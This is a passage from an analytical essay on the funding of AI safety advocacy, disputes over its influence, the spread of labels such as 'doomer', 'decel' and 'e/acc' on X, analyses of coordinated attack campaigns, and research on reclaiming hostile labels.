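Sacks took the figure from Weiss-Blatt, who explained it in a post on X (preserved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks). Her two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, left out the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. Adding FLI's $665 million gives about $1.17 billion or $1.55 billion, which Weiss-Blatt summarised as "over $1 billion".

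FLI therefore accounts for 57% of the lower total and 43% of the higher one, and about three quarters of its share came from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reported that he had expected the gift to raise $10–25 million at most, but FLI got about $500 million. A large part of the supposed campaign budget thus came from a donor who did not expect to give so much and has since distanced himself from the institute because it turned to cultural and political advocacy.

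The total also combines the earlier sums, which were grants that funders had paid out, with the $665 million that one organisation received, whether or not it has spent the money.

Much of the rest paid for research. Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants includes $4.1 million for Epoch AI, which measures trends in the technology, and $775,000 for a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Other recipients do campaign, most obviously FLI. But to support calling the billion "propaganda money", Sacks would need to show how much of it went on persuading the public, and nobody has published that figure.

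Weiss-Blatt's original sum deliberately excluded work on more immediate problems such as bias, privacy and jobs. It also excluded investments. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another leading donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. Those stakes are a better reason for suspicion than most of the grants.

A billion dollars over about eleven years is a lot for a small field but not for a worldwide cause. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, estimates that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023 alone. It uses the comparison to ask for more money, so it has an interest in making the field look underfunded.

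Later versions of the claim cite much larger sums and are less informative. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the New York Post cited a report by a conservative group, the Bull Moose Project, saying that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. The Post presented this as spending by "doomers", which Pixel Envy called deceptive. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* put Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011 at $7 billion and described it as a major force in global health and animal welfare. The $5.9 billion must therefore include a lot of spending unrelated to AI.

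### Whether the money bought the beliefs

Critics are right that EA donors paid for much of the field, and some infer that the people who received the money don't mean what they say. Weiss-Blatt's *Bait-and-Switch* article contains the most damaging evidence about EA's honesty, a series of old forum posts by prominent members. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the parts of EA unrelated to existential risk mattered only because they might draw people into "the actual plot". Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, agreed that effective altruists should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

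Donors who came to fund malaria nets had reason to feel misled by this. The posts are good evidence that some leaders cared more about AI than they admitted in public. They are equally good evidence that these leaders' fear of AI was real, since they cared about it years before there was much money in the subject.

Funding can distort a debate even when everyone in it is sincere. Suppose 100 people study AI and 20 of them fear it will cause human extinction. If a donor pays 15 of those 20 to work in Washington, and nobody pays the other 80 to go there, a senator will meet mostly frightened experts. An AI and biosecurity researcher, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding, described something like this to Politico in an article that *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reposted. The researcher said Washington had "skipped entirely over" the work on whether there is a risk at all. This is only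 one person's account, but the problem is likely in a field with one dominant funder.

The problem may get worse, because groups that ought to scrutinise Anthropic could soon depend on people whom Anthropic made rich. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Pirate Wires estimated that well over $100 billion could become available for philanthropy once OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Semafor called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

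### Whether the money created public concern

Sacks's evidence for a manufactured panic was the Stanford comparison of Chinese and American optimism, which he cited again at Davos two months later. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the donors' money. The same report put optimism at 39% in the United States, but also at 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where Washington think tanks can hardly explain the low figures. It also found that American optimism had risen four points since 2022, a period when donors spent heavily and both open letters appeared.

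A better test would ask whether people who have never heard of EA are also worried. No published poll seems to have asked both questions, but a rough estimate is possible. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Futrelle, who dislikes EA, wrote that the vast majority of Americans have never heard of it. If 20% have heard of it and all of them are worried, the other 43 points must come from the remaining 80%, so about 54% of people who have never heard of EA are worried too.

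This rules out the idea that only EA's followers are afraid, but not indirect influence, because a reader can absorb a message without knowing who paid for it. The best evidence of such influence concerns journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, NBC News and other outlets and pays their salaries with money from Open Philanthropy, FLI and similar donors. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* called the arrangement a "Billionaire-Backed AI Fear Factory". Donor-funded reporters probably do increase AI coverage, and an outlet that accepts them should tell its readers. To show that these reporters manufactured public fear, a critic would have to compare their articles with those of colleagues paid by the outlets, and show that the difference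 changed readers' minds.

People also have many other reasons to distrust AI. Roytburg's article included the objection that most of them worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the donors' main concerns. The idea that machines could wipe out humanity was already in *The Terminator* in 1984, thirty years before the first grant in Weiss-Blatt's total. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. A billion-dollar publicity campaign should have made this widely known earlier.

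Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy and posts on the EA Forum as lukeprog, said that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes, "not from splashy public communications". His account counts against Sacks's claim of a publicity campaign, but it supports Politico's earlier, more careful reporting on influence over officials.

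### Whether the groups act together

Weiss-Blatt concluded that the ecosystem was "not a grassroots movement" but a "top down one". She has mapped hundreds of organisations, and her newsletter drew on *Map of AI Safety v2*, a directory that people in AI safety had published themselves, which suggests they were not trying to hide the network. The map shows that the groups exist and often share a funder, but it does not show that they follow a common plan, as a coordinated campaign would.

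EA-linked groups plainly disagree on AI policy. Some want to halt the development of advanced AI, while Open Philanthropy has funded safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies developing it. The Center for AI Safety once got most of its money from Moskovitz's foundation, yet its MisAnthropic Statement urged the public to reject a company in which Moskovitz had been an early investor. These conflicts suggest that no one was directing the network from the top.

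Critics of the warnings also disagree about who is behind them. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to damaging research findings by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies talk about future catastrophes to avoid regulation now, while Sacks blames the same talk for a push towards too much regulation.

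### The same charge against the industry

Safety advocates say much the same about their opponents' money. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political network built around super PACs, launched in August 2025 with $100 million, Fortune (2025) reported. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Michael Kleinman of FLI called the network a "$100m Hail Mary pass to block meaningful guardrails", according to Newstalk ZB. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, replied that the other side had spent a decade building think tanks and policy organisations. Sacks later started his own AI super PAC.

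The factual part of this charge is also true. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, counted more than $400 million in political contributions from AI and cryptocurrency companies and their executives in the 2026 election cycle. Weiss-Blatt's billion dollars works out to about $90 million a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since White's includes cryptocurrency and Weiss-Blatt's includes laboratories, but they make it hard to portray accelerationists as the poor side.

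The money doesn't prove that accelerationists are insincere either. Andreessen may believe his manifesto and still profit from it. He has a more direct financial interest than most EA donors, because his firm makes money if politicians agree with him, while a donor who funds a think tank normally loses money by doing so. The difference is less clear for donors who also hold Anthropic shares.

Industry spending hasn't manufactured public support either, since most Americans remain worried. The two sides differ most on the charge of coordination. Leading the Future is openly a coordinated campaign, with staff, target candidates and an allied nonprofit to counter "anti-innovation narratives". The word "campaign" describes it more accurately than it describes hundreds of laboratories, charities and blogs. But Leading the Future doesn't represent the whole industry. White found that two rival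 AI super PACs spent nearly $10 million against each other in one New York congressional primary. Safety advocates complain about industry money in politics, but some of it now supports their side. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that favours AI safety.

Suspicion about funding can also harm people before anyone has shown that it is justified. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had supported AI safety bills, for his communications with Musk. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home. OpenAI called this "a routine step in litigation", according to *The Influence Machine*, while Calvin said it was the most stressful period of his professional life. A company may reasonably ask whether a competitor is paying its critics, but OpenAI could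 not have judged the merits of the bills from the answer.

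## How the labels spread on X

David Sacks publicised the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" on X (called Twitter until July 2023), where most of the other labels in this dispute also became common. Investors picked up the slang from pseudonymous accounts in 2022 and 2023, and journalists explained it to outsiders when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Podcast hosts brought it into government in 2025. By September 2026, an official US Defense Department account was using "effective altruism" as an insult.

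### Jokes, audio rooms and profile names

The first e/acc posts had a tiny audience. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* lists a joke from 19 June 2022 about a flag for the movement, which got just over 200 likes in ten months. Two posts that October got about as many. A popular joke on Twitter can get that many likes in minutes, so for most of 2022 e/acc was an in-joke among people who already followed one another.

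Supporters met mainly in Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms that any user could open. These suited a movement of anonymous people, because regulars could get to know each other's voices and opinions without learning anyone's name. Supporters published their longer manifestos on Substack, a newsletter platform.

The slash in "e/acc" also helped the label spread, because earlier accelerationists had already used such names to show which group they belonged to. By 2023 Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had put "e/acc" in their profiles. A label in a display name appears above every post by that user. Followers who had never read the movement's arguments about thermodynamics could see that a famous investor belonged to e/acc, and could join by typing the same five characters. People hoping to raise money from Andreessen or Tan had an extra reason to notice.

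Adding the label to a profile name took almost no effort, so the movement may have looked larger and more committed than it was. This is hard to check now because a profile shows only its current name.

"Doomer" and "decel" spread differently, because people used them for their opponents. Both words are short enough to be a complete reply. A stranger could answer a safety advocate's long post about AI risk with just "decel", where her readers would see it. If she quoted the reply to complain, she showed the insult to her followers too. Some supporters of a pause later put a pause symbol in their display names, as e/acc supporters had done with their label.

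### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said little except that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Users of X concluded that "decels" had removed an accelerationist, because two of the directors had ties to effective altruism. The board then seemed to confirm this story by choosing Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, since he had said two months earlier that he wanted AI development to slow down.

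This was one of the biggest business stories of the year, and many people discussing it used words that most readers had never seen, so journalists had to explain them. TechCrunch described the split between e/acc and the decels on the third day, in the article from which Cambridge Dictionary later took its example. More articles followed in December, when Forbes revealed who ran the Beff Jezos account.

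Once a few publications have explained a word, other journalists can use it without defining it. Journalists writing about "e/acc" also needed a name for its opponents, so readers usually learned the labels in pairs. A newcomer could easily conclude that everyone in AI belonged to one of two sides.

The labels were probably a bad explanation of Altman's dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, also said the reason was his dishonesty. Many people first met "doomer" and "decel" in coverage of a dispute that was probably about something else, and by the time the review came out, the words were in use apart from that story.

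### From podcasts into government

On X, a label usually comes with a sentence or two of argument, but a podcast host can repeat it for an hour among friends. Sacks, who was by then also the White House's adviser on AI, did this with his All-In co-hosts in June 2025.

The following month, Fortune (2025) reported, the All-In podcast and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, hosted the event in Washington at which the administration presented its AI Action Plan. Sacks, whose policy it was, went through the 28-page plan on stage with his co-hosts and interviewed guests including Vice President JD Vance and Jensen Huang. Another Fortune (2025) article called the day "a victory lap for the so-called AI 'accelerationists'". The magazine apparently expected its readers to know the word by then.

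These officials were already using the slang before they took office, but they could make the same case without it. In Paris in February 2025, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, treated Vance's speech and Sacks's talk of doomers as expressions of the same view. A search for "doomer" would find Sacks's version but miss Vance's, so counting labels is an imperfect way to measure how far a frame has spread.

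### Coxon's thread and the response

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation thread on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, put its views at 173 million by 25 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with two earlier resignations over safety:

| Who resigned | When | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
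| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so 173 million views does not mean that 173 million people read the post. It still got 28 times as many views as Leike's, though its message was similar and its author was less senior.

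Lichtenberg suggested that the public was readier to listen. Polls had found opinion turning against data centres in February and March, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was not good to build them rapidly. Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic also backed him in public. Lichtenberg also suggested an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim coming to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right, nor is the repetition of "doomer cult" by thousands of people evidence for that label.

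A few days after Coxon's thread, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Donald Trump soon responded. He told Huang on Monday 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Trump also posted on Truth Social, his own network, that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post, which the left-wing magazine Mother Jones quoted, he said that people who feared AI and disliked data centres were "the same people" who had warned about climate change, and called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

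"Hoax" is a harsher charge than "doomer" because it accuses someone of lying, while a doomer may be sincerely wrong. Trump's post also treated a researcher who fears extinction and a homeowner who objects to a noisy building next door as part of the same conspiracy.

By 15 September, the X account of the Defense Department's research and engineering office had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting, and added that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" Johnston noted that the White House shared the post. Another post from the account began "No dooming". According to *P(doom)*, an opinion piece by Mathur (2026) in a student newspaper, an account linked to the department posted on 16 September that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

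The office's head, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". He also claimed that a "coordinated campaign" was frightening people into decisions that would help established companies. Michael had once worked at Klout, which scored people on their popularity on social media.

The slogans themselves had become news by 17 September, when Gold (2026) wrote in Semafor that the Trump administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy (*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*).

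### How opponents carried the slogan further

"Effective altruism" was a strange choice for a slogan because the phrase is long and most Americans didn't know it. But its obscurity may have helped, because journalists had to explain it, as they had explained "decel" in 2023. Scribner (15 September) and Forlini (23 September) both told readers what the movement believed and that the government considered it a danger.

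People the labels targeted also helped spread them. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, opened a syndicated column by quoting the Pentagon's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". In the Spanish version, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, which a Mexican newspaper published, he said he had first taken the post containing it for satire. He defended the movement with figures, including an estimate that donations to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell will save more than 340,000 lives. His answer was good, but it also took the slogan to readers in Mexico who might never have seen it.

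Earlier in 2026, Pete Hegseth had accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. The EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduced his attack for effective altruists to discuss.

People who quote an insulting post about AI in order to condemn it can bring it more views. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, made the same point about a different campaign. After the singer Kesha objected that officials had used her song in a video celebrating war, he replied on X that such complaints give "more attention and more view counts to our videos", the Daily Herald reported.

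Staying silent is also risky, since people who have heard only the insult may believe it. By November the leaders of the effective altruism movement had decided to respond. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, saw an opportunity because "people are curious to learn about us now", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He cited attendance at an October conference in New York as a sign of recovery.

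Newspapers also made accusations that had little to do with AI. The New York Post called effective altruists a "group of woke elitists", then ran an article about the private life of Nate Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's institute. Mother Jones complained that that article barely discussed his work. On X, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

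In the same week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers, who worked outside the White House, circulated among staff there. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quoted the memo's claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". The adviser named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement, though Amodei says he isn't a member. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without tying any of them to Amodei. The memo could give conservative readers several new reasons to dislike people who say AI is dangerous, though none of those reasons helps anyone decide whether it is.

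Trump tried to rename the technology itself. He asked his followers on X to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, but an executive order then adopted "Super Intelligence". On 8 October he announced that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had promised to change his AI company's name to match. The government's website was still at ai.gov, and SI.gov led to an error page.

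"Doomer" spread over years without anyone directing it. A president can put a new term on official websites in a day, and executives who want his favour have a reason to repeat it, but that doesn't show that anyone else will.

### The Model Republic analysis

Tyler Johnston made the most detailed attempt to measure the backlash. He runs the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, and published his analysis in the newsletter Model Republic. He wanted to know whether the critics of AI safety were independent sceptics or part of a campaign connected to the industry and the White House.

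Johnston searched X for chosen keywords and, with the help of AI tools, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including these four:

- Effective altruism is a "doomer cult".
- AI safety belongs to the "woke left".
- METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, deserves criticism.
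- Existing liability laws can do the work of new regulation.

He then charted how often the accounts made each attack. All nine attacks had been around for a long time, and all rose sharply just after Coxon's thread. Johnston thought Amodei's essay, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, probably explained the sudden interest in METR. He also charted how often each account posted about each subject daily.

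Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. Johnston named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, the White House and Leading the Future. He also named Innovation Council Action, a political group with industry ties, and Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. He concluded that this overlapping network had largely generated and amplified the recent attacks.

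Johnston reported some evidence that the posts did not come from a single campaign. Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", posted heavily but had no known ties to the industry. A few critics were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses safety fears as industry hype. Johnston also acknowledged that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too. He complained that people who accused those groups of running an influence campaign were running one themselves.

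### What the analysis can show

Johnston is a party to the dispute and has spent much of 2026 investigating the groups he named, so he had expectations about what he would find. That doesn't make his charts wrong, but he chose the keywords, accounts and nine categories, and another researcher might have chosen differently. The AI tools that helped him collect posts could also have missed some or misread sarcasm, which is common in this debate.

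The choice of accounts is a more serious problem, because Johnston selected people who were promoting the attacks. Suppose 520 accounts each criticise effective altruism in just one week of the year, a different ten each week, so the weekly total never changes. A researcher who searches in the second week of September finds the ten accounts active then. If he charts their posts for the whole year, he sees 51 quiet weeks and a burst after Coxon's thread. Johnston's accounts had posted some of these attacks before, so his data are less misleading than this invented example, but his method would still exaggerate any rise.

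Attacks on effective altruists probably did increase, since the Defense Department and the New York Post joined in during the same weeks. It is harder to tell whether they grew faster than other posts about AI. If posts about AI rose from 100,000 a day to a million, and attacks from 1,000 to 10,000, attacks would increase tenfold but remain 1% of the conversation. Public attention to AI certainly jumped. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the pollster David Shor as saying that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues.

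Johnston also did not count the many labels that safety advocates use, so his analysis can't show which side was more insulting, or whether one side provoked the other. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, for example, Shapira interviewed Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining Anthropic, and described another employee as "one of the most egocentric and hubristic people ever". The episode's page lists her arguments on Twitter, many of them with other people who worry about AI.

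Nobody seems to have published an independent count of "doomer", "decel" or "e/acc" on X, or of "reckless" as safety advocates use it. To make a useful count, researchers would need to take a random sample of posts about AI from several months before and after Coxon's thread, search it for both sides' labels, and read a portion of the posts themselves, since some users call themselves doomers as a joke. X has charged high prices for bulk access to posts since 2023, which may be one reason nobody has done this. Without such a count, claims about which label grew fastest rest on anecdotes and on the accounts Johnston selected.

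### Whether anyone coordinated the attacks

A rise in similar posts after a famous event is poor evidence of coordination, because independent critics would react to the same news. Other evidence could separate the two explanations better:

| Evidence | If critics acted independently | If someone coordinated them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks rise after Coxon's thread | Expected | Expected |
| Critics share employers or funders | Common | Common |
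| Many accounts post almost the same sentences | Rare, unless they copy each other | Common |
| Payments or instructions to post | None | Likely, but usually hidden |

Johnston's September analysis found a rise and shared connections, which fit both explanations. People who invest in AI companies tend to know each other, dislike regulation and read the same posts, so they could produce the patterns in Johnston's charts without coordinating what they said.

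The White House shared the Defense Department's post, and officials repeated its theme on television. These messages were openly official, but they are weak evidence that the government directed the private accounts.

Johnston had better evidence in an earlier piece, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), which pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers. The posts, all from January, attacked a bill to keep advanced chips from China. Shared wording is stronger evidence of a paid campaign than shared timing, though influencers also copy each other without being paid. That case concerned chips, so it shows at most that such campaigns happen in AI politics.

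Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked an X account called "Doomers are dumb" to Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future. The account appeared in July 2025, ten days after the nonprofit filed its founding documents, and at first posted ordinary crude jokes. In October, around the time the nonprofit began campaigning publicly, the account switched to AI and started arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic who claimed to have quit his job to warn people. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

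Lorenz and Johnston connected both the account that mocked doomers and the one that posed as a doomer to Build American AI, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. If they are right, the same people ran both. The invented doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" and compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects. A reader who took him for a real safety advocate would have thought that safety advocates were violent. A count of "doomer" posts on X would also have included posts from both sides of the staged quarrel.

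The matching dates are suggestive, but they don't establish who approved the accounts. In a separate case, Johnston found Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that a third-party vendor had used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the arrangement. This may be true, since political groups often hire firms that hire other firms. Such subcontracting also lets a group benefit from a campaign and later disown it.

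Accelerationists make the reverse accusation. The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleged in its investigation *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that effective altruists had planned to exploit the Hugging Face attack, the July employee letter and Coxon's resignation. It noted that a congressman introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It also linked the leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise the letter, to effective altruism through their previous jobs and donations. One of them had held an EA Forum account since 2015.

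This has the same weakness as Johnston's September analysis. People who have worried about AI for a decade tend to know each other, and they naturally use a shocking event to argue for what they already wanted. A congressman can also have a bill ready before he has an occasion to introduce it. Guidelight and Encode, another advocacy group, did help with the letter, but its supporters acknowledged this. As for Coxon, Obsolete doubted that a fake grassroots campaign could reach so many people so quickly, since AI companies would otherwise have used one to repair their own reputation. Friends may still have helped share the thread at the start, but sharing a friend's post under one's own name is ordinary politics, unlike inventing a violent opponent to argue with.

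## Which side adopted the other's terms

Some AI safety advocates call themselves doomers, although the word is also used as an insult, as in the name of "Jonathan Doomer", the invented AI sceptic on X. Social scientists use the term reappropriation when people adopt a hostile label that others have applied to them. Opponents can also keep part of a term and give it a new purpose, or use it against the people who popularised it. Journalists can start to use it as an ordinary name.

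Safety advocates seem to have borrowed slightly more than accelerationists, though the difference is small and depends on whom one counts. Eight terms have fared like this:

| Term | Who introduced it | Did its targets adopt it? | Did anyone turn it on its users? | Do journalists use it as a plain description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Peak-oil forums; critics spread it in the AI debate | A few did | No well-known case | Yes |
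| Decel | Supporters of e/acc | No well-known case | Yes, on Donald Trump | Sometimes, with an explanation |
| Accelerationist | Benjamin Noys, as a criticism | Yes | No well-known case | Yes |
| The "/acc" suffix | Earlier accelerationists; e/acc made it famous | It had no target, but Vitalik Buterin borrowed it | Partly, in Buterin's "d/acc" | With an explanation |
| Regulatory capture | Economists; Andreessen and Sacks aimed the charge at AI safety rules | Yes, as a charge against others | Yes, on opponents of regulation | Usually as an allegation |
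| Industrial complex | President Eisenhower; Sacks applied it to doomers | No | The accusation, but not the phrase | As Sacks's phrase |
| P(doom) | Safety advocates | It had no target, but outsiders use it | Partly, since "doomer" echoes it | Yes, with a short explanation |
| Safety | In general use; safety advocates took it as their name | It had no target, but AI companies use it | Yes, in "the 'safety' cartel" | Yes |

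Of the terms in the table, only "accelerationist" has gone from insult to proud self-description to ordinary name. Philosophers had brought about most of that change before ChatGPT existed.

### What reappropriation is thought to do

The psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues tested the idea in ten experiments, which they published in 2013 as *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*. In their theory, people who use a slur claim the right to name another group. Members of that group who use the word for themselves contest that right, which should make them look more powerful and the word less damaging.

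The Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur* describes an experiment in which volunteers thought of a slur against their own social group. Half then recalled a time when their group had power, and the other half a time when it was powerless. Those who recalled power were much more willing to apply the slur to themselves. In a similar experiment, this willingness depended on the group's power, not the person's own.

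In other experiments in the series, people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a negative word, observers saw them and their group as more powerful, and the word itself seemed less negative. Plain descriptions such as "woman" had none of these effects.

The experiments were fairly small. *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets* (Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2023) noted that two of the experiments averaged about 74 participants and found effects of between 0.52 and 0.65 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.52, about 70% of one group would score above the other group's average.

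Bianchi and his colleagues repeated the work with 158 men in Britain and Portugal, nearly all of them gay. Each man recalled an occasion when he had used a homophobic word for himself, or when a gay man or a heterosexual man had used one for him. On a scale from 1 to 7, the men rated the word's negativity at 6.25 when it came from a heterosexual man, 4.33 when they had used it themselves and 3.93 when it came from another gay man. A second study, in which 99 gay men each recalled all three situations, found much the same pattern.

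These results are hard to interpret because the men were remembering different kinds of events. In the first study, 85% of the incidents with heterosexual men were plain insults or attacks, compared with 11% of the incidents in which men had labelled themselves. Control over the word is only one of many reasons a joke among friends feels better than an attack.

Adopting a slur can also hurt the person who does it. *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) summarises seven studies by Gloria Cheng, Jennifer Whitson and Cynthia Wang that compared reclaiming a slur ("I am X") with rejecting it ("I am not X"). In one, participants thought they were chatting with a woman called Minji, whose blog title either reclaimed or rejected a slur against Asians. Those who saw the reclaimed slur were less likely to want Minji to lead their next task. Across the studies, reclaiming a slur weakened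 it more than rejecting it did, but observers found the speaker less likeable and less worthy of a job.

"Doomer" is much milder than any of these words, and it describes an opinion, which a person can give up. The difference may matter, because the philosopher Mihaela Popa-Wyatt notes in *Reclamation* that the benefits of reclaiming a label haven't appeared with ones such as "Nazi", where people think the contempt is justified. Someone who considers fear of AI foolish may think contempt for "doomers" is justified too, and to them a speaker who adopts the word will seem to be admitting to foolishness. But a group needn't be an oppressed minority to try to reclaim a label. Popa-Wyatt's example is the Trump supporters who proudly called themselves "deplorables" after Hillary Clinton had used the word against them.

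Popa-Wyatt also describes three levels of success, taken from earlier work by Galinsky. At the first, individuals call themselves by the word. At the second, the group adopts it as a rallying symbol, as Queer Nation activists did in New York in 1990. At the third, outsiders accept the word's new, positive meaning.

### Safety advocates who call themselves doomers

Liron Shapira has gone further than most in accepting the name "doomer." In mid-2024 he started Doom Debates, a YouTube show and podcast on which he argues with guests about whether AI will destroy humanity. In one episode, *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, he says, "I myself am a longtime AI doomer," and dates his worry to 2007, when he began reading Yudkowsky. Another episode is titled *How an AI Doomer Sees The World* (2025). He has even defended the harsher word "fearmongering," which he told another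 podcast "gets a bad rap."

The name suits his show, which invites people to disagree with him, because it states his view in a word. He doesn't need to seem neutral, but a scientist who testifies to a legislature does, so the lesson of the Minji experiment applies more to her. She could make the word a little more respectable by saying "I'm a doomer," but some legislators would stop listening.

Shapira also uses "doomer" for safety advocates as a group. After an attack on Sam Altman's property in 2026, a guest on *Doom Debates!* argued that Yudkowsky's language had helped cause it. In the episode notes, Shapira explained why "AI doomers" were not calling for violence. The label was a disadvantage here, because anyone who accepts a shared name has to answer for what other people do under it.

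Other safety advocates reject the word. The 2023 post *Some reasons to not say doomer* acknowledged that "doomer" might become accepted like "Rats", a nickname for members of the rationalist community that may have begun as an insult but now bothers hardly anyone. The author still objected to turning a forecast into an identity, but found "rationalist" less troubling because belonging to a community doesn't usually change with the evidence.

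Dony Christie, who organises events for people worried about AI, doesn't complain about being called a "doomer", but he doesn't embrace the word either. A reporter for Marketplace, an American public radio programme, visited a picnic he held in a San Francisco park and wrote that he takes the label "in stride". Christie compared himself to a night watchman.

"Doomer" has therefore reached the first of Popa-Wyatt's levels, but not clearly the second, since none of the best-known safety organisations has the word in its name and nobody has made it the slogan of a march or open letter.

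### From insult to heading

Journalists adopted "doomer" anyway. *Doomers and boosters*, an article by the news agency AFP that the South African broadcaster eNCA published on 15 September 2026, put Amodei, Hinton, Max Tegmark and Yudkowsky under the heading "The doomers". It used the word without quotation marks and did not mention that some of these people might dislike it. It introduced their opponents as "the accelerationists", also without qualification.

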